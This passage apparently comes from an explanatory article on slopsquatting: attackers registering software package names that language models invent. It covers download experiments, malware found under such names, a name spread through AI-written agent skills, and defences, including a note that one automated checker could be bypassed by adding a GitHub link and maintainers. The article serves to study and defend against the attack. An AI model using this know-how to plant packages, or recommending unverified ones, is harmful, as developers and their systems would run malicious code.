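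Lanyado searched GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended huggingface-cli. For instance, the README (the introductory instructions) of an Alibaba research project included a step for installing it. Hugging Face itself referred to the package in one of its projects and removed the reference after Lanyado reported it. Such references could have led people to the package even if they had never asked a model about it. It is unclear whether the people who wrote the references got the name from a model.

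The test shows that an unclaimed but plausible name can attract thousands of downloads. If the package had been malicious, it could have run harmful code on many of the computers that downloaded it. But the test does not show how many of the downloads resulted from a model's advice. A better experiment would publish empty packages under several names that models often invent and several equally plausible names that they don't, then compare the downloads. The larger study by Spracklen and colleagues does not answer this question either, because they decided on ethical grounds not to publish packages under hallucinated names.

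### Registrations and suspected attacks since 2024

People occasionally register names that models have invented. In November 2026, Churilov checked the 2,282 names that his five models had invented in April and found that someone had since registered 25 of them, or about 1%. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm had removed it. Two were empty, and he did not inspect the contents of the other 22. He also did not measure how often people register similar names that no model has invented, so some or all of the registrations may have had nothing to do with AI.

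Churilov accidentally made his list of shared names public on 30 April 2026, and it stayed online for six months, which let him test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. People registered one of the 104 names, about the same rate as for the names he had not published. The test was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and few attackers may have noticed the list, since its archived copy had only 20 downloads.

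Churilov also found that at least 23 of the package names his models suggested had previously hosted malware. The attackers may have picked these names for other reasons, such as their similarity to real packages, and the models may have learned them while the malware was online. Thirteen of the names were on npm, which had replaced the malware with its own placeholders, so an attacker could not simply register those names again.

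The clearest case of an AI-invented name spreading in the real world is react-codeshift, which looks like a blend of two real npm packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to 47 AI-written skills for AI agents that a developer added to a GitHub project in October 2025. By January 2026, 237 projects contained the name, mostly because people had copied the original project. A model had to invent the name only once for it to reach all of them, so an invented name can spread even if models don't repeat it.

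Eriksen registered react-codeshift himself, with harmless contents, before an attacker could. It had about 74 downloads on the first day and one to four on each of the next five days. He attributes the later downloads to AI agents that were following the skills, which is plausible, but people could have made some of them. React-codeshift had far fewer downloads than huggingface-cli.

PhantomRaven is a larger case, but it is less clearly linked to AI hallucinations. In October 2025, Koi Security reported 126 npm packages, with more than 86,000 downloads in total, that secretly fetched code from an outside server and collected information about the user's computer. Koi Security attributed the names to AI hallucinations but did not show that any model had recommended them. One of the packages, unused-imports, drops the prefix from the name of the real package eslint-plugin-unused-imports, and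 a person could shorten the name in the same way.

Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, reported 88 more of these packages and suggested that some of the names relied on developers leaving out a prefix. The packages' creator then told them that the project was security research meant to show companies that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj found no sign that the code had taken passwords or other secrets. But the code collected far more information than a harmless test would need, and nothing in the packages mentioned research.

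Such cases are common enough to make counts of malicious packages misleading. According to OpenSourceMalware, researchers seeking rewards for finding security flaws were responsible for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a public database, between October 2024 and January 2025.

In August 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious packages on npm. The Hacker News (2026) quoted a researcher who said the names appeared to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Random generation seems more likely. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes names that combine recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words, and does not connect them to AI models.

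In July, Kovacs (2026) reported in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers had also demonstrated a version of the attack on popular AI assistants, using hallucinated names to run their own code through them.

### Defences

Lanyado advises developers to verify a model's recommendations and to investigate any package they do not know by checking how many people use it, how well its authors maintain it, whether it has known vulnerabilities and when it first appeared. He also recommends running a security scan before putting the package into a finished product.

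Checking only that a package exists is not enough. The check catches names that nobody has registered, but a malicious package passes as soon as an attacker publishes it. A real package that does something other than what the user needs also passes. Software developer Tim Schipper (2026) points out on his blog that the PyPI package tabula formats text tables and was last updated in 2012, while someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs tabula-py.

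A high download count doesn't prove that a package is safe, as huggingface-cli showed. Durnas recommends checking who published the package and when. A package is suspicious if it is presented as part of a well-known project but was published last week by an unknown account.

Raj and Sahu automated some of these checks. Their software first looks a package up on PyPI. If the package exists, it estimates how suspicious the package is, mainly from the number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. If the software still flags a package after the model's second attempt, a larger model takes over. In their test of 300 prompts, 62% of the first answers contained no flagged packages, and the later attempts raised this to 76%. For the remaining 24%, the user would see a warning not to install the packages.

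The software itself classified which answers were clean, so the 76% does not measure safety. Raj and Sahu did not show that any of the existing packages it flagged, such as tabula, were malicious. An attacker who knew how the software worked could probably get past it by adding a GitHub link and more maintainers. The larger model helped little, since it failed on about 84% of the prompts that the smaller one had failed on. Both were Llama models from Meta. A model from another company might make fewer of the same mistakes, but Raj and Sahu did not test this.

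Another defence is retrieval-augmented generation, which adds registry information to the prompt. It lowered the hallucination rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and programming language that Djire and colleagues tested. When the researchers put made-up package names in the prompts, the two methods that worked best were retrieval-augmented generation and having the model review and correct its own answer. But registry information has the same weakness as an existence check, because once an attacker has published a package, the registry lists it alongside the real ones.

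Registries could block invented names before anyone publishes under them, but they could not realistically block them all, since Spracklen and colleagues alone collected 205,474. Registries can use the same repetition that helps attackers to decide which names to block first. The 104 names that all five models Churilov tested invented would be a good start, since the models gave them so often. PyPI and npm already prevent outsiders from registering some of these names.
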